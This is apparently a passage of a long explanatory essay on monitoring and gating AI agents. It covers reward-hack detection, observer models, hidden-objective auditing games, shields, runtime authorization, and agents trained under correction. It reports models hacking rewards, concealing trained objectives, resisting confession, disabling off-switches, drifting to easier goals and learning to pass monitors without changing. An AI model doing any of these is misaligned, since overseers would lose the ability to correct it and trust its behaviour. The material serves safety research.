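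As a remedy, Yan and Hewitt propose reward description training. The developers don't have to know what is wrong with the reward, but they do have to train the model twice:

1. During the first training run, they save the model's answers to 50 test prompts every ten steps, along with the rewards.
2. They pick the five prompts whose rewards varied most. Another language model compares the answers and writes eight possible descriptions of what the reward favours.
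3. They add each description to the original model's prompt and keep the one that raises its reward the most.
4. They start training again from the original model, with the chosen description in half of the prompts. But they train the model to produce the resulting reasoning and answers from prompts without the description, so that it learns to state the aim unprompted.

After this, the monitor caught 85% of the hacks on average. One model wrote in its reasoning, "We need to produce buggy solution." The models still hacked in 79% of their attempts, so the method mainly made bad behaviour easier to see. The descriptions may be just as useful to the developers. One correctly described a reward that favoured Gemini's response regardless of quality. A developer who read this could fix the reward before training on it again.

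The experiment used a deliberately faulty reward and fairly small models, so the 18% is not an estimate for AI systems in general. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Training an agent against a monitor that reads its reasoning can make the reasoning even less informative.

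### Asking the agent about itself

A monitor can also ask the agent what it did and why. But ordinary training rewards an agent more for accurate statements about the world than for accurate statements about itself, and an agent that has lied may repeat the lie.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports an attempt to train Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available model, to answer questions accurately about what it does in its usual role as an assistant. The model answers these questions in a second role, called the observer. Both roles use the same network, so the observer can draw on the computation that produced the assistant's answer.

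The researchers trained the observer on about 50,000 examples. In half of them, the observer had to predict something about the assistant's response to a prompt. In the other half, the researchers instructed the assistant to adopt some trait, such as talking like a pirate, and then asked the observer about the response without showing it the instruction. Another language model wrote the correct answers after seeing the assistant's responses.

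The researchers then tested the observer on five kinds of misbehaviour that weren't in its training. One was sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. They took personal disputes from an online forum and repeatedly asked the assistant whether the poster was in the wrong. When its answers were consistent, they asked again with the user expressing the opposite opinion. They counted the case as sycophantic if the assistant switched to the user's view at least four times out of five. They then gave a monitor one such conversation, and it had to judge whether the assistant would have answered differently without the user's opinion.

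The researchers scored each method by AUROC. This is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. These are the averages over the five tests:

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Asking the assistant after honesty training | 0.864 |
| Another, more capable model reads the conversation | 0.828 |
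| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the original assistant | 0.776 |

Honesty training in this table means further training on examples of honest answers. An activation oracle is a language model trained to interpret activations, here a copy of Qwen with a small set of extra trained parameters. The researchers recorded activations from every layer of the assistant as it processed a conversation, inserted them into the same layers of the copy, and asked the copy a question in plain English. Unlike a probe, which is built for a single question, an oracle can answer questions that nobody prepared labelled examples for. However, it can also produce a plausible answer that the activations don't support.

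Sharing a network with the assistant seems to help the observer, since two larger models trained on the same examples scored only 0.684 and 0.647. But as the researchers acknowledge, the observer may just have learned to predict the assistant's behaviour well, without reading the assistant's internal state.

Observer training also made the assistant easier for other methods to monitor. On sycophantic conversations, the activation oracle's score rose from 0.638 with the original assistant to 0.829 after observer training. Honesty training left the score almost unchanged at 0.639, although asking the assistant directly worked better than before. Honesty training seems to have changed what the assistant says about itself, while observer training may also have made its activations easier to interpret.

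This comparison covers only sycophancy, and the test cases differed because the researchers had to collect new conversations from each version of the assistant. Observer training also changed the assistant's behavior, so engineers who use this method are monitoring a somewhat different agent from the one they started with. The assistant's answers became shorter, and only 34% of the training answers about hidden traits still fitted its new responses.

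A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. In another of the five tests, the assistant answered science questions from users who claimed to have a harmful purpose. The researchers found 73 cases in which it changed its usual answer and 3,983 in which it didn't. They tested the monitors on equal numbers of each, and the observer had an AUROC of 0.814. A monitor with about that score might catch 70% of the lies and wrongly flag 25% of the honest answers. Over the full set, it would then flag about 51 lies and 996 honest answers, so roughly 95% of its flags would be false alarms.

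The five tests are also mostly about what the assistant did or would do, such as whether it lied or cheated on a test. The researchers didn't try the observer on models with a planted hidden objective. If an assistant became misaligned, the observer might be affected too, because the two share a network.

### Searching for a planted motive

A monitor can check for sycophancy if someone already suspects it, but Colognese's overseer would have to find every objective, including ones nobody has thought to check for. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden objective and another group has to identify it.

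In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams of investigators to identify the hidden objective, and three succeeded. This shows that people can sometimes find a motive that a model was trained to conceal. But four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and investigators can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

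In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human investigators with an AI agent so that they could run the game thousands of times. They created 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or trying to make users emotionally attached to it. They trained half of the models on sample conversations showing the behaviour and half on documents describing it, then trained all of them to resist confessing.

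The investigator could chat with the target model and, in most versions of the experiment, use one other tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. Chat alone succeeded in 35.5% of runs, and the best tool raised this to 58%. That tool used another language model to write many varied openings of ordinary text, which the target then continued without the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered activations did worse than the best tool. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models, but were slightly worse on average than chat alone on models with stronger training against confession.

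The activations often contained useful evidence. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. The number rose to 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can often label, and to 14 with an activation oracle. In another model, which wrote programs that only appeared to solve impossible problems, the autoencoder found features related to programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and still didn't work out what the model was doing.

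A different tool altered activations to make the models more honest. The models then often confessed to misconduct they hadn't committed, and the investigator wasted time on false leads. The investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%.

Success in these games is limited evidence that a monitor could find a naturally acquired proxy drive. Some of the hidden behaviours aren't really motives, such as becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may leave clearer traces than ones that develop gradually in training. Even with these planted behaviours, no tool improved on chat alone by more than about two percentage points on the hardest quarter of their models.

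### Judging a motive once it is found

Suppose a monitor reads the dust collector's drive perfectly and reports that the robot wants dust in its vacuum cleaner. An engineer could easily approve that drive because it sounds right for a cleaning robot. To see the problem, the engineer has to work out that the drive would lead the robot to empty a plant pot. Detecting a motive shows what the agent is aiming for, but judging it requires predicting what the agent would do in other situations and having a standard for whether the result is acceptable.

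Yan and Hewitt's remedy led to a failure at the second step. In the judging task, the correct reward favoured equal scores because people had liked the two responses equally. After reward description training, models trained on this reward openly reasoned about giving a near-tie regardless of quality. The researchers had rewarded exactly this behaviour, but the monitor wrongly flagged it as suspicious.

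The overseer may not understand the objective of a more capable system. Colognese suggests that a predictive model could translate the objective into a description of the outcome, but the description may leave out what matters, such as that the happy people it shows were forced to look happy. He considers a more modest rule, under which the overseer allows only objectives it can evaluate as good and shuts the system down whenever it can't evaluate one. This would limit the agent to fairly simple goals, and the overseer would still have to detect every objective.

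People may also be reluctant to act on internal evidence alone. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that a suspicious probe reading probably wouldn't persuade the relevant people to respond strongly, even if the method was very well supported. An automatic gate could act on the reading without anyone being persuaded, but people would still have to agree to install it and to keep it running after disruptive false alarms.

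A reading can also guide a search for behavioural evidence. When the autoencoder found features related to regulation, the investigator in *AuditBench* questioned the model about AI policy until its answers revealed its bias. Similarly, an engineer who suspects that a robot has a drive to collect dust from any source can test this by putting a potted plant in the test room.

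## How is a gate built that can stop, replace or defer an action?

A monitor that finds a bad plan or motive needs a way to act on it. If the dust collector's software sends commands straight to the motors, the monitor can warn the owner but can't prevent the collector from emptying the soil out of a plant pot. A gate therefore has to sit between the agent and everything the agent can affect.

### From a proposed action to a decision

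The gate holds back each proposed action while the monitor predicts its effect and compares that with the standard, and then allows, blocks, replaces or defers the action. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* expresses the prediction and the comparison as two functions. If s is the current state and t is the proposed action, Δ(s, t) is the state the action should lead to, and Π labels each state "Allow" or "Block". The action runs only if:

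Π(Δ(s, t)) = Allow

If the action runs, the predicted state becomes the new current state. Otherwise the monitor discards the prediction.

Blocking an action is enough only when doing nothing is safe. The dust collector can hold its nozzle still, but a moving car keeps moving if the gate withholds a steering command. When doing nothing is unsafe, the gate needs a fallback action, such as braking, and has to start it early enough for it to work.

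Suppose a car is travelling towards a cliff at 30 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. It needs 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. A gate that predicts only one second ahead would not detect the fall until the car was 30 metres from the edge, too late to stop. The gate has to start braking at least 75 metres from the edge, before anything has gone wrong.

### Computing a shield

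*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to compute such limits in advance. Engineers supply a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment, and an algorithm builds a shield from them.

One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A learning agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save energy. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch.

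The rule is in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step", X means "at the next step", and each step lasts a second:

G(level > 0)

G(level < 100)

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

The third line requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more steps. A fourth line requires a valve that has just opened to stay open for two more steps.

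The resulting shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres could flow in and none flow out. Starting from 94 litres, the level could therefore reach 100 and break the rule. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres. If the valve closed at 3 litres, the tank could run dry before the valve was allowed to open again.

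To find these limits, the algorithm treats control as a game. At each step, the environment makes any move that the model permits, and the controller responds with an action. The algorithm starts with the set of states that break the rule. It then adds every state in which the environment has a move that leaves the controller no way to avoid the states already in the set, and repeats until there are no more to add. From any of the remaining states, the controller can obey the rule forever. The shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to one of those remaining states. The tank's game has 602 states, and computing a shield for it took less than a second.

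### Before or after the agent's choice

A shield placed before the agent's choice gives the agent a list of only the safe actions, while one placed after the choice replaces the chosen action only if it is unsafe. The second arrangement also works on an agent that has finished training, since the agent needs no information about the shield.

The replacement may not be a good action. In the basic design, the shield picks any safe action, so the tank might stay within its limits but waste energy. If the agent ranks several actions, the shield can use the highest-ranked safe one and has to pick another only if they are all unsafe. The shield's placement can also affect what an agent learns if it trains under the shield, but the safety guarantee doesn't depend on this.

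### What the guarantee covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shielded system never breaks the rule and that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, forbidding an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, no later action by the agent could rule out a violation.

The proofs assume nothing about the agent's motives, so they apply to an agent with a proxy drive. But they do assume that the environment stays within the model. If a burst pipe drained the tank at 5 litres per second, the shield would still let the agent close the valve at 4 litres, and the tank would be dry in under a second. The game counts any state that contradicts the model as a win for the controller, so from then on the shield permits every action. Engineers could treat such a contradiction as an alarm and switch to a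 fallback that doesn't rely on the model.

The model can be much cruder than the real environment as long as it includes everything the environment might do, but a cruder model leads to more false alarms. For example, the shield stops the agent from opening the valve at 94 litres even if someone is running a bath and the tank couldn't overflow.

In a simulated driving test, the only input the shield needed was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The car moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees, so it needed about 23 pixels to turn away from a wall straight ahead. The shielded car never crashed, while an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

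The researchers also shielded an agent playing Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine picks up divers and has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The agent learned from the screen, but the shield got the depth, oxygen level and number of divers directly from the simulator. A shield for a real submarine would have to rely on sensors, and its guarantee would hold only if the sensors' readings were right.

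### Predicting the result of a tool call

A language-model agent with access to a computer can take so many different actions that nobody can list every state it might reach. A gate for such an agent can instead track only the facts that matter to a particular rule.

In an example from *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, an agent runs a redaction tool on one file to remove sensitive data, combines the result with a second file and sends it to an outside company. The monitor has to predict whether the outgoing file would contain sensitive data. The first file has a 90% chance of containing some, the second has a 20% chance, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. If these risks were independent, the calculation would be:

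Risk from the first file: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

Total risk: 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272

But the tool might fail only when the first file contains sensitive data, which raises the first risk to 0.1. If it also fails only when the second file is clean, the risks add up to 0.3. If the company blocks anything with a risk of 0.3 or more, a gate that assumes independence sends the file, but one that considers the worst case blocks it.

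Calculating the exact worst-case risk takes too long for most real runs, so the monitor calculates an upper bound instead. Calculating the bound took an average of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on two sets of agent tasks. In one set, with the risk threshold set at 50%, the monitor blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk was above the threshold and no others. A monitor that first rounded each probability to yes or no caught only 70% of those actions. The probabilities were randomly generated, so this tested the calculation and not real classifiers.

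Over a long run, the worst-case estimate can climb towards 100% even if each risk is small, and the gate then blocks harmless actions. Agents also write and run their own scripts, whose effects nobody can describe in advance.

### Measuring drift from the task

Another approach is to check whether an action fits the task, without predicting its consequences. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this while an agent retries a task it has failed. The system converts the intent (the task plus advice based on the failed attempt) and the agent's latest action into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then scores how different they are. A destructive action counts as drift at a score of 0.35, an information-gathering action at 0.55, and most other actions at 0.50.

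The system uses a moving average of the scores to avoid reacting to a single exploratory step. Suppose the average is 0.20, each new score has a weight of 0.3, and the agent's actions begin to score 0.70. The average rises to 0.35, then 0.46, then 0.53. An ordinary action would not trigger a correction until the third step, so the tolerance for exploration also delays the response to real drift.

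AgentTether is a weaker gate than a shield because it checks a tool call only after the tool has run. It then adds a correction to the tool's result before the agent reads it. The correction comes too late to stop a mistaken payment, for example, but it may prevent the next one.

Zhao and colleagues tested the system on 83 banking tasks that an agent had initially failed. With corrections during the run, the agent completed 13 tasks that it had failed with advice alone, but it failed 3 that it had completed with advice alone. The 13 completed tasks received an average of 11.3 corrections, and the 3 failed ones received an average of 29.3. Repeated warnings about a necessary action may have led the agent to keep changing its plan instead of taking the action. Most corrections in the 13 completed tasks were reminders about unfinished steps, so the result is little evidence for the drift score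 itself.

### When each action is permitted but the plan is not

An agent that works for a long time also sets itself new subgoals, and these can change what it is trying to achieve. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, give the example of an agent investigating why a software release failed. It may select an unreviewed version, record a review, and send live traffic to that version, even though live traffic must never reach a version that nobody has reviewed.

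| Step | Permitted plan | Changed plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Select the unreviewed version | Select the unreviewed version |
| 2 | Record a review | Send live traffic to it |
| 3 | Send live traffic to it | |

Every action in both plans is on the list of permitted actions. A gate that checks only this list must treat the request to send live traffic the same way in both plans, so it either blocks the reviewed release or allows the unreviewed one. Checking the final state would reveal the problem, but only after customers were using the unreviewed software.

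The agent has also replaced its goal with an easier one. In the changed plan, the task counts as complete once the live service responds, whether or not there has been a review.

Zhu and Wang therefore built a gate that checks changes to the plan as well as actions. At the start, the user approves a contract that specifies the permitted sequences of actions, the forbidden states, the available resources, the outstanding obligations and what counts as success. The gate's main test for a new subgoal is:

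K_new ⊆ K_parent ∩ L_rest

K_new is the set of action sequences that the new subgoal could lead to. K_parent is the set that the goal above it still permits, and L_rest is the set that the contract still permits after what the agent has already done. A subgoal can narrow the agent's options but not widen them.

After the agent selects the unreviewed version, the contract still permits it to send live traffic, but only after recording a review. The gate rejects the changed plan before the agent can ask to move any traffic. Stopping there is a safe fallback because no customer is using the selected version, and the agent can still propose a plan that includes the review.

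If the gate can't determine whether a change is acceptable, its verdict is "indeterminate". If the policy or relevant circumstances have changed since the gate approved the plan, the agent has to get approval again. In both cases, the agent can't take any protected action in the meantime. The agent's explanation of how a subgoal serves the task doesn't affect the verdict, which is useful if a proxy drive produced the subgoal.

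The researchers tested the gate on 48 pairs of cases, each with an acceptable and an unacceptable version of the same workflow. It completed every acceptable version and stopped every unacceptable one. The list of permitted actions let 33 unacceptable versions reach a forbidden state. A stronger check, which considered the agent's full history and planned actions, prevented all 33 of these violations but passed 11 unacceptable versions. In 10 of these 11, the agent had expanded its access to resources or relied on an outdated approval. The researchers wrote the cases themselves and no language model chose the actions, so the test shows that the logic works but not how often real agents change their goals.

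The gate's proofs assume that every protected action passes through the gate and that its model of those actions' effects is correct. The number of orderings it must check also grows quickly when the steps of different subgoals can interleave. Two five-step subgoals can interleave in 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252 ways, just within the prototype's limit of 256, but the 924 ways for two six-step subgoals exceed that limit, so the verdict would be "indeterminate".

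### Actions that the monitor doesn't record

A monitor can check only the events it records. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) describes an email agent that reads a message, leaks a password and then sends a reply. If the monitor records only reading and replying, the agent appears to have followed the rules. The paper suggests forbidding everything that the designers haven't explicitly allowed.

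The way a monitor records events can also change its verdict. Suppose only one agent may hold a resource at a time, and an agent hands a resource to a helper. The same run obeys this rule if the monitor records the agent's release of the resource before the helper starts, but breaks it if the monitor records the release after the helper finishes.

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system that forbids everything by default. An agent has to declare which files, websites and tools it needs before it starts, and the system gives it an interface with only those functions. An agent that didn't declare a need for network access would have no command for opening a connection. The declared functions could still be harmful in combination, for example if an agent read confidential data and put it in a public report. The system would therefore also label data by its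 source and use the labels to restrict where the data can go.

OpenAI paused access to a model trained for long tasks after limited internal use revealed failures that its existing tests had missed, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It used the failures to write new tests and improve the model's alignment. It also began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more visibility and control, then restored limited access. Because OpenAI made these changes together, the restored access isn't evidence that the monitoring works on its own. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict every behaviour, so developers also need close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause or roll back.

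### Thresholds, risk tiers and second reviewers

A gate that relies on a score needs a threshold. When bad actions are rare, most flags can be false alarms, as with the monitors that looked for lies. Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are bad. The monitor flags 90% of the bad actions and 1% of the acceptable ones.

Bad actions caught: 100 × 0.9 = 90

False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

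Total flags: 90 + 9,999 = 10,089

Fewer than 1% of the flags are right, and 10 bad actions still get through. At two minutes per flag, the review would take a person about 336 hours. For half the flags to be right, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one acceptable action in 11,000.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by setting different thresholds for different levels of risk. Suppose 10,000 of the actions are high-risk, such as payments and deletions, and 80 of the 100 bad actions are among them. A sensitive threshold for these might detect 95% of the bad actions and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. A less sensitive threshold for the remaining actions might detect 50% of the bad ones and wrongly flag 0.1% of the harmless ones.

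| Risk tier | Bad actions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk actions | 76 of 80 | 496 |
| All other actions | 10 of 20 | 990 |
| Total | 86 of 100 | 1,486 |

The gate catches four fewer bad actions overall, but it raises about 85% fewer false alarms and misses four high-risk bad actions instead of eight. The fallback can also depend on the tier. For instance, AgenticOS would require a person to confirm actions such as sending emails, deploying services or transferring money. But tiers for individual actions don't help when several low-risk actions are harmful only in combination.

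A second reviewer can also reduce false alarms by checking the flagged actions. In AgentTether, another language model does this for high-risk drift warnings. If the second reviewer had the same error rates as the first monitor, and their errors were independent, it would confirm 81 of the 90 bad actions and about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. About 45% of the remaining flags would then be right, but the number of missed bad actions would rise from 10 to 19.

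If missing a bad action is worse than stopping a good one, both reviewers can check every action, and the gate can block anything that either flags. It would then catch 99 of the 100 bad actions but raise about 19,900 false alarms.

These improvements disappear if both reviewers make the same mistakes. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* gives the example of running the same redaction tool on a file twice. A tool that misses a piece of personal data the first time will miss it again, so if one run fails with probability p, both fail with probability p. If the runs were independent, both would fail with probability p². Similarly, two identical monitors would catch the same 90 bad actions and raise the same 9,999 false alarms.

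A human reviewer may make different mistakes from a model, but too many approval requests can tire them. With the original monitor, the reviewer would see about 111 false alarms for every bad action and might start approving requests without reading them.

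## What does correction by a gate teach the agent?

A gate keeps the soil in the plant pot whether or not the robot learns from the refusal. But if the robot is still learning, each refusal becomes part of its experience, and it might learn to leave the plant alone or to go for the soil when the monitor can't see it.

### When the agent's choice isn't what happens

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that the lesson depends on the learning algorithm. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for each action in each state. The standard model assumes that whatever the agent chooses is what happens. Langlois and Everitt drop this assumption by adding one function:

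P_A(a | π, s)

This is the probability that action a actually happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. Suppose a robot beside a plant would empty the pot with probability 0.5, vacuum the floor with probability 0.3 and wait with probability 0.2. If a gate rules out emptying the pot and scales up the other probabilities, the robot vacuums with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and waits with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. P_A can depend on the whole policy, so it can represent a supervisor who first checks what the agent would do in another state, or who reads a network's activations before letting it act.

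An agent can adapt to a gate by seeking states where the gate interferes less, for example by hiding from the supervisor or disabling an off-switch. Langlois and Everitt call the incentive to do this an adversarial state incentive. An agent can also change its policy so that the gate allows its current action, perhaps by making its network look harmless to a monitor that reads activations. They call this second incentive an adversarial policy incentive.

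### One supervisor, four algorithms

Their main test is a tiny one. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. In either place, it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward:

| | Complete | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 |

Aborting the task gives a reward of −3. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor replaces the agent's real action with an abort. In 10% of episodes, the environment sends the agent to whichever of reality or the simulation it didn't choose, so the agent gets some experience of both.

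Q-learning, a common algorithm, keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every state. After each step, it moves the entry for the action that happened towards:

reward + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, γ is a discount on later rewards, and the maximum is the table's highest value for any action in s′. When the supervisor intervenes, the −3 goes into the entry for aborting, because that is the action actually taken. The entry for exploiting the flaw in reality stays at 3. The maximum also assumes that the agent will be free to take the highest-valued action next, so entering reality still looks like the best choice. The agent therefore keeps entering reality, trying to exploit the flaw and getting −3.

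Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the value of one particular next action instead of the maximum over all of them. With a gate in place, that action could be defined in two ways. Virtual Sarsa draws it from the agent's own policy, whether or not it happens, and so ignores the supervisor just as Q-learning does. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that did happen, so it learns that entering reality ends in an abort. Its agent goes to the simulation and exploits the flaw there, where nobody intervenes. But Empirical Sarsa doesn't account for a correction to the current action, so if its agent is already in reality, it still tries to exploit the flaw.

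Evolution strategies have no table of values. They try variations of the whole policy and move towards those that earn the most reward. In this test, they found a policy that completes the task properly in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. Leaving out the discount, the average rewards are:

| Algorithm | Goes to | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6 |
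| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and did the task properly everywhere would average 1.8. None of the algorithms found this policy in any of 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest reward may be the best ones to have, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

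An agent that ignores corrections can also ignore damage to itself. In a small grid world, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then become random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drink it because they ignore the random moves, just as they ignore a supervisor's corrections. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoid the whisky, but in another grid world they disable an off-switch that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa mostly leave alone.

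Engineers can sometimes get the right behaviour in both cases by deciding what to record as the agent's action. If they record the move the agent chose and treat its stumble as part of the environment, Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. The same decision comes up with language-model agents. A gate like the one in *Soteria* sends its refusals to the agent as messages. If engineers train on such runs and record the proposed tool call as the action, the refusal becomes part of the environment, and even Q-learning would learn from it. The agent might learn to make acceptable calls, or to word unacceptable ones so that they pass.

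The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action, not large neural networks. They also require the agent to keep taking every action in every state. A gate that always blocks an action breaks this condition, and the agent never finds out what the action would have led to.

### Taking the shield away

This gap in the agent's experience matters if someone later removes the gate. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) studied it with a two-player version of the video game Snake. Each player steers a snake through a network of corridors and wins by eating all its own apples first or by cutting off the other snake. At every crossing, a shield calculates the risk of a collision in each corridor and blocks those that are too risky.

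The researchers trained four agents with a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network. One had no shield. Another had a strict shield, which blocked any corridor with a collision risk above 1% unless every corridor was that risky. The other two had shields that also gave the agent a penalty of 100 points for each action they blocked, one with the strict limit and one with a limit of 50%. All the shielded agents earned more during training than the unshielded one. Each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict shield:

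| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with the strict shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

With the shield in place, the agents look almost the same. With the shield removed, the agent that had trained without it won the most games. That agent had also broken the safety rule less often than the others in regular tests during training. A good record behind a gate is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would behave without one.

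It makes sense that the agent with the plain shield did worst, because it had never crashed and so had no reason to rate a dangerous corridor below a safe one. The penalties should have supplied that reason, but they helped only partly. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty may come too early. A shielded agent gets the penalty for an action that could lead to a crash several moves later, whereas an unshielded agent gets it when it crashes, which may be easier to learn from.

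Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, got a more encouraging result. They used six grid tasks in which the agent sees only part of its situation. In one, it has to cross a floor with traps to reach an exit, and it can observe only whether it is standing on a trap or at the exit. The shield was active for the first 1,000 episodes. The researchers then either switched it off at once or phased it out by applying it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. They counted safety violations over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six tasks:

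| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |
| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |

The agents that started with a shield kept an advantage after losing it, especially when they lost it gradually. One likely reason the result differs from Snake is that these agents kept learning. When the shield began to let some bad actions through, the agents received penalties and could adjust. The Snake agents lost their shield only during the tests, so they could not learn from their first crashes.

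The rewards also differed. Apples and collisions in Snake give an unprotected agent plenty of feedback, while reward in the grid tasks is so rare that an unprotected agent may hardly ever see any. On the floor with traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average without a shield. With a shield, it couldn't crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps, so it got feedback it would otherwise have missed. The main algorithm in the grid tasks was also different, and neither study varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

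Neither result is a good reason to remove a gate that protects people. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that an agent needs its shield after training as well as during it. Carr and colleagues suggest phasing out a shield when it is too cautious and the states it rules out are unfortunate but not dangerous. Even their best unshielded agents occasionally broke the rule.

### Retraining on a monitor's feedback

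These shields only kept agents away from danger. A monitor's judgements could also be a training signal meant to change what the agent pursues. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024) describes an early attempt at this with the mouse that learned to run to the upper right corner of a maze instead of to the cheese.

They trained the mouse for two-thirds of its planned 75 million steps, with the cheese always in or near that corner. They then showed GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, examples of the mouse's behaviour and asked how it might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, the model pointed out that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart. The researchers then let the mouse run in mazes with cheese in random places and had GPT-4 choose the better path from each of several pairs. They trained a reward model,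 a network that predicts a score, on these choices. The mouse spent the last third of its training back in the original mazes, with the reward model supplying its reward.

With the new reward, the mouse became better at finding cheese placed outside the region where it had appeared during training, even though it had never trained in such mazes. Its test score improved for seven sizes of that region, most at size 4. At size 1, where the corner and the cheese were practically the same place, the new reward made no difference. Even with a better reward, correction seems to have required at least some training mazes in which the cheese was away from the corner.

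GPT-4 solved only 10% of the mazes itself, all of them needing three moves or fewer, but it was right 77% of the time when judging whether a given path reached the cheese, against 50% for guessing. So a monitor may be able to improve an agent that is better at the task than the monitor is. But the result comes from one simple game, and the researchers had told GPT-4 that the goal was the cheese. They also report that, whichever way the mouse was trained, it always learned a location rather than a feature such as the look of the cheese, so the feedback made the proxy less harmful without replacing it with the intended drive.

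### What gets past the monitor

A monitor's errors matter more once designers use its verdicts to choose or change agents. Suppose they have 1,000 candidate agents from different training runs. Of these, 900 have the intended drive, 90 have a proxy drive that the monitor detects, and 10 have a proxy drive that it misses. The monitor raises no false alarms.

If the designers reject every candidate that the monitor flags, 910 remain and 10 of those have a proxy drive:

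10/910 ≈ 1.1%

The share of proxies has fallen from 10% to about 1.1%, a big improvement, but the monitor can't detect any of the proxies that are left. Running it again on the 910 would give no new information, because all of them would pass.

Now suppose that the designers keep the 90 flagged agents and train them, with a penalty for every flag, until the monitor stops flagging them. Some will acquire the intended drive. Others may keep a proxy drive and lose only the signs of it. If two-thirds of them really change, 30 agents join the 10 that the monitor already missed:

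40/1,000 = 4%

If all 90 flagged agents learn to pass without really changing, the share of proxies is still 10%, but the gate can no longer detect any of them. Penalizing the flagged agents gives a lower share of proxies than rejecting them only if none of the 90 learns to pass without changing.

Rejection also has limits. It wastes the cost of training 90 agents, and a developer may be able to afford only one large training run. It also depends on good candidates being common. Suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 agents have the intended drive, 980 have a proxy that the monitor detects, and 10 have a proxy that it misses. After rejection, half of the remaining agents have a proxy drive, even though the monitor detects proxies as reliably as before.

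### The dispute over training against monitors

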